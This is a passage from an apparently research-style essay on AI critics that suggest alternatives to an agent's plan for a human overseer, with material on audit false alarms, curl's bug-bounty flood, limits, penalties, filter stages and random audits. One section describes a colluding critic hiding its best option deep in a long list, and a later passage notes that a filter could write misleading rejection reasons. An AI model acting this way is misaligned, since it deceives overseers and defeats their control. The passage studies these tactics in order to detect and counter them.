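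The order of the steps may explain part of the result. Jin and Chen's longest prompt required the model to give its verdict first and then justify it. Mahmud compared both orders and found that three weaker models made fewer false rejections when they reasoned before the verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Asking for careful reasoning after the verdict did not help. These results favor having a critic compare the options before it says whether it objects.

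Having models read a program more times finds more faults but also raises more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had one company's model audit programs that another company's model had written. The faulty programs had all passed visible tests, so their faults were hard to see. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of correct programs, and twenty readings pooled across three groups of models caught 48.2% but flagged 36.0% of correct programs. If 2% of programs were faulty, fewer than 5% of the flagged programs would be faulty with either eight or twenty readings.

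Some of these false alarms came from misunderstanding the task. In a study of scientific code, Dong first gave the auditor a whole research problem, and it flagged some steps because they did not solve all of it. After Dong rewrote the task around the single step, the auditor flagged 36.0% of correct code instead of 68.7%, but it also caught less of the faulty code, 72.8% instead of 87.7%. A critic probably needs to be told exactly what the overseer is deciding, or it will propose alternatives to some other decision.

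### The flood of reports at curl

Outside the laboratory, software projects that pay for reports of security flaws have had to deal with flooding. The project behind curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explained why in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Since 2019 the programme had paid out more than $100,000 and uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to be real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were.

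Stenberg blamed AI-generated reports of imaginary flaws, worse reports from people, and a habit of exaggerating small findings without helping to fix them. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to make up problems. A critic rewarded for every objection has much the same incentive.

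By April the invented reports had almost stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, and that more of the others described ordinary bugs. Ending the payments may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because AI tools were improving in the same months and many other projects told him they saw the same change.

That confirmed rate happens to match the one in six from the earlier arithmetic, and the curl team regards it as high quality. The team was next overwhelmed by the number of reports, which was about double the 2025 rate. In *The pressure*, a post Willison (2026) dates to 26 May, Stenberg reported more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his days checking claims, writing patches and drafting announcements. A confirmed rate that was manageable in 2024 was exhausting at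 that volume. An overseer could have the same trouble with a critic whose suggestions are mostly sound.

Even a short list can take hours to check. In another post, Stenberg describes how Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After the team had spent several hours on them, only one, of low severity, was left. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. In *ignore the slop*, he writes that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. He would rather have a short first paragraph written by a person, with the full report below it.

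In 2026, HackerOne, whose platform curl used, paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws, and pointed to the balance between discovering flaws and being able to fix them. It did not complain of false reports. The Node.js project then paused its own bounty because HackerOne's programme had funded it, as *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.

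### Hiding an alternative in a long list

A critic that colludes with the agent gains when the overseer misses its best suggestion. It could list forty alternatives to the rebuild and put the transaction log thirty-seventh. If the overseer has time to consider only five and starts at the top, she never reaches the log. If she picks five at random, she has a one in eight chance of seeing it. The critic has still listed the log, so nobody can accuse it of withholding that option.

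A critic that used this trick would also pass the planted cases described earlier. The developer should count a mention of the log only if it appears near the top of the list, or if a test overseer who reads the list then chooses the log.

Developers can help tell accidental flooding from deliberate flooding by comparing the critic's lists with and without a planted good alternative. A critic that merely over-reports should produce about as many irrelevant options in both cases. If its lists are much longer when there is a good alternative, and that alternative tends to be far down, the flooding is less likely to be accidental.

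So far, strategic flooding is more a theoretical worry than an observed behaviour. DeepMind's critics wrote long critiques because longer ones won more verdicts, and they had no better option to hide. The agent might also flood the overseer with options if asked to list its own alternatives.

### Limits, thresholds and penalties

The simplest remedy is a limit, such as DeepMind's 150-word cap on each critique. A limit of three alternatives per decision would prevent the list of forty, but it would not reduce the 98 false alternatives in the earlier example, where the critic never made more than one suggestion per decision. Reducing those requires a limit across decisions. If the critic could raise only 30 alternatives in 1,000 decisions, the overseer would see all 18 real ones if it ranked them perfectly, but only about five if its ranking were no better than chance.

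Models are often poor at ranking, though, and in the medical study a limit of one would have lost half of AMIE's correct answers. The best limit also depends on the information given with each option. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked language models to pick the best of two or three chess moves in *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*. When each move came with a short sequence of likely play, the model o1-mini chose correctly 64.1% of the time with two moves and 65.0% with three. When each came with only a general strategic reason, its score fell from 58.8% with two moves to 35.0% with three, about what guessing would give. These are old models, and people may respond differently, but an overseer may well cope with a longer list if each option comes with a concrete description of what would happen.

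With a threshold of importance, the critic proposes an alternative only if the improvement is large enough. In the database case, a threshold of 10 points would remove the night rebuild, which gains only 2, and keep the log, which gains 25. This works only if the critic can estimate the improvement, and Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at judging how serious a flaw is. Thresholds can also remove far too much. Over eight readings, one auditor in Dong's study commented on 59.1% of the faulty programs, but rated the problem serious enough to block the program in fewer than 4%.

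Developers could also penalise the critic for each alternative that the overseer rejects. If it gains 1 point when she accepts and loses $c$ when she refuses, speaking up pays only when her chance of accepting is above

$$\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$ this is 50%, which would shorten the list. But in the earlier example she had a 40% chance of accepting the log and a 70% chance of accepting the vendor's snapshot, so the penalty would stop the critic from proposing the log while still letting it recommend the snapshot, which is worse than the agent's plan. She is most likely to refuse unfamiliar alternatives, which are also the ones she most needs a critic for. Where alternatives can be tested, it would be better to penalise only those shown to be worse.

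Stenberg considered something similar when people suggested charging a small fee for each report. He chose the simpler option of dropping the reward, partly because international payments are a burden and partly because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

### Checking alternatives before the overseer reads them

Another approach is to let the critic propose freely and filter out bad suggestions before they reach the overseer. This works well when a computer can test the suggestions. Stenberg says that proposed code changes, unlike written reports, have not become a problem for curl, because nobody has to look at one until it has passed some 200 automated jobs. Jin and Chen propose a similar filter for reviewers that reject code. The reviewer must supply a corrected version, and the filter tests both versions to see whether the correction was needed. For the database,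 the critic could replay the log on a replica before it proposes anything.

Tests can miss errors they were not built to detect. In one of Dong's studies, a program checked whether every number in reports of scientific results matched its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared everywhere. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25. A filter that passed only the flags the program could confirm would have discarded all 23.

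Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote*, the method behind the false OpenSSL finding, filters suspected software flaws in four stages.

1. One agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to refute it. The refuters see the claim but not the argument for it.
2. Two new agents defend the claim and three attack it, some with the full background and some with almost none.
3. Agents test the flaw by running code where possible, and others challenge its severity rating.
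4. A model from a different family reviews a short summary.

The process removed about 79% of some 171 suspected flaws. The first stage removed about 63%, and the last stage, which used a different model family, caught only about five that the earlier stages had let through. Agarwal calculated most of these figures afterwards, from campaigns run under changing rules. In two later campaigns that followed the final procedure, the process removed 25 of 30 suspected flaws.

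Stages like these can improve a list considerably. Suppose a real alternative has a 90% chance of passing each of four stages and a false one has a 50% chance. Of the 18 real alternatives in the earlier example, about 12 get through, along with about 6 of the 98 false ones. About two in three of the remaining alternatives are real, but the overseer never sees the six real ones that were filtered out. This calculation assumes that the stages make independent errors. If every reviewer dismisses the log for the same reason, extra stages add little.

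*Opera*, by Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), limits the flow of proposals in another way. Its critic watches a coding agent at work and keeps at most one note open at a time. At each review, the critic either lets the agent continue or raises a single problem, with evidence, a small correction, and a criterion for deciding when the problem is gone. A separate audit accepts or rejects the note but cannot rewrite it. The audit rejects optional tidying and reminders that add no new evidence. An accepted note stays open until its original criterion is met, even if the advice changes.

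With one mid-sized model as the agent, Opera raised the share of tasks solved from 65.9% to 73.8% on one benchmark, from 75.3% to 79.3% on another and from 32.4% to 41.3% on a third. The best of four rival critics came within two points each time, and because the comparison tests whole systems, it doesn't show how much the one-note rule contributed. Opera also advises an agent that can act on one correction and come back for the next, whereas an overseer about to approve something irreversible may not get a second note. If the open note is about the night rebuild, a note about the log has to wait, and the agent may have restored the backup by then.

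### Who chooses what the overseer sees

All these remedies let a model decide which alternatives reach the overseer. With a limit or a threshold, the critic decides, and with staged filtering, the reviewing models do. The overseer turned to a critic because the agent could choose the foil that suited it, but a filter that passes only one of ten alternatives also chooses the foil. If that one is the vendor's snapshot, she is no better off than if the agent had picked it.

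Adding a second filter to check the first only moves the choice to the second filter. A filter that can accept or reject alternatives but not rewrite them, as in Opera, is more limited because it can't add a weak foil of its own, but it can still reject every strong one.

The overseer could do the filtering herself, as the contractors did with CriticGPT's comments, but then she has to do the reading she was trying to avoid. She may also discard good options, as the doctors seem to have done with AMIE's suggestions. A compromise is to show her a few alternatives in full and one line for each of the others, giving the reason it was rejected. She could read "Replay the transaction log: rejected, log assumed to be on the damaged disk" in seconds and ask an administrator whether the assumption is true. Reading 98 such lines over 1,000 decisions is hardly any work, though a strategic filter could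 write misleading reasons.

Random audits of the discarded alternatives can partly address this problem. Someone other than the filter draws a sample, and a specialist investigates each alternative properly or tests it on a copy of the system. In the example with four stages, the filter discarded 98 alternatives, six of them real. A random sample of ten has about an even chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of thirty has a 90% chance. The results also give a rough estimate of how many good alternatives the filter is losing, which can't be worked out from the filter's own records.

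The sample to recheck has to be drawn at random from all the alternatives, including those the reviewers agreed on, because a unanimous judgment can be wrong. Agarwal's reviewers unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, that later received a public vulnerability number. The finding survived because the procedure lets a person bring back a candidate that every agent has rejected. Audits can also correct the scoring. Dong read the flags that an auditor had raised on supposedly clean reports and data, and found that some pointed to real defects accidentally introduced while preparing the items.

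An audit will usually come too late to change the decision it examines. If the filter discards the log today and the audit picks it up next month, the company will already have lost a day's orders. Audits of irreversible actions should therefore take place before the agent acts, even if only a few can be checked. If the filter cannot predict which cases will be audited, it also has an incentive to treat all of them honestly, provided that developers act on what the audits find. But an audit can only recover an alternative that some critic has proposed, and the auditor must be able to recognise a good one.
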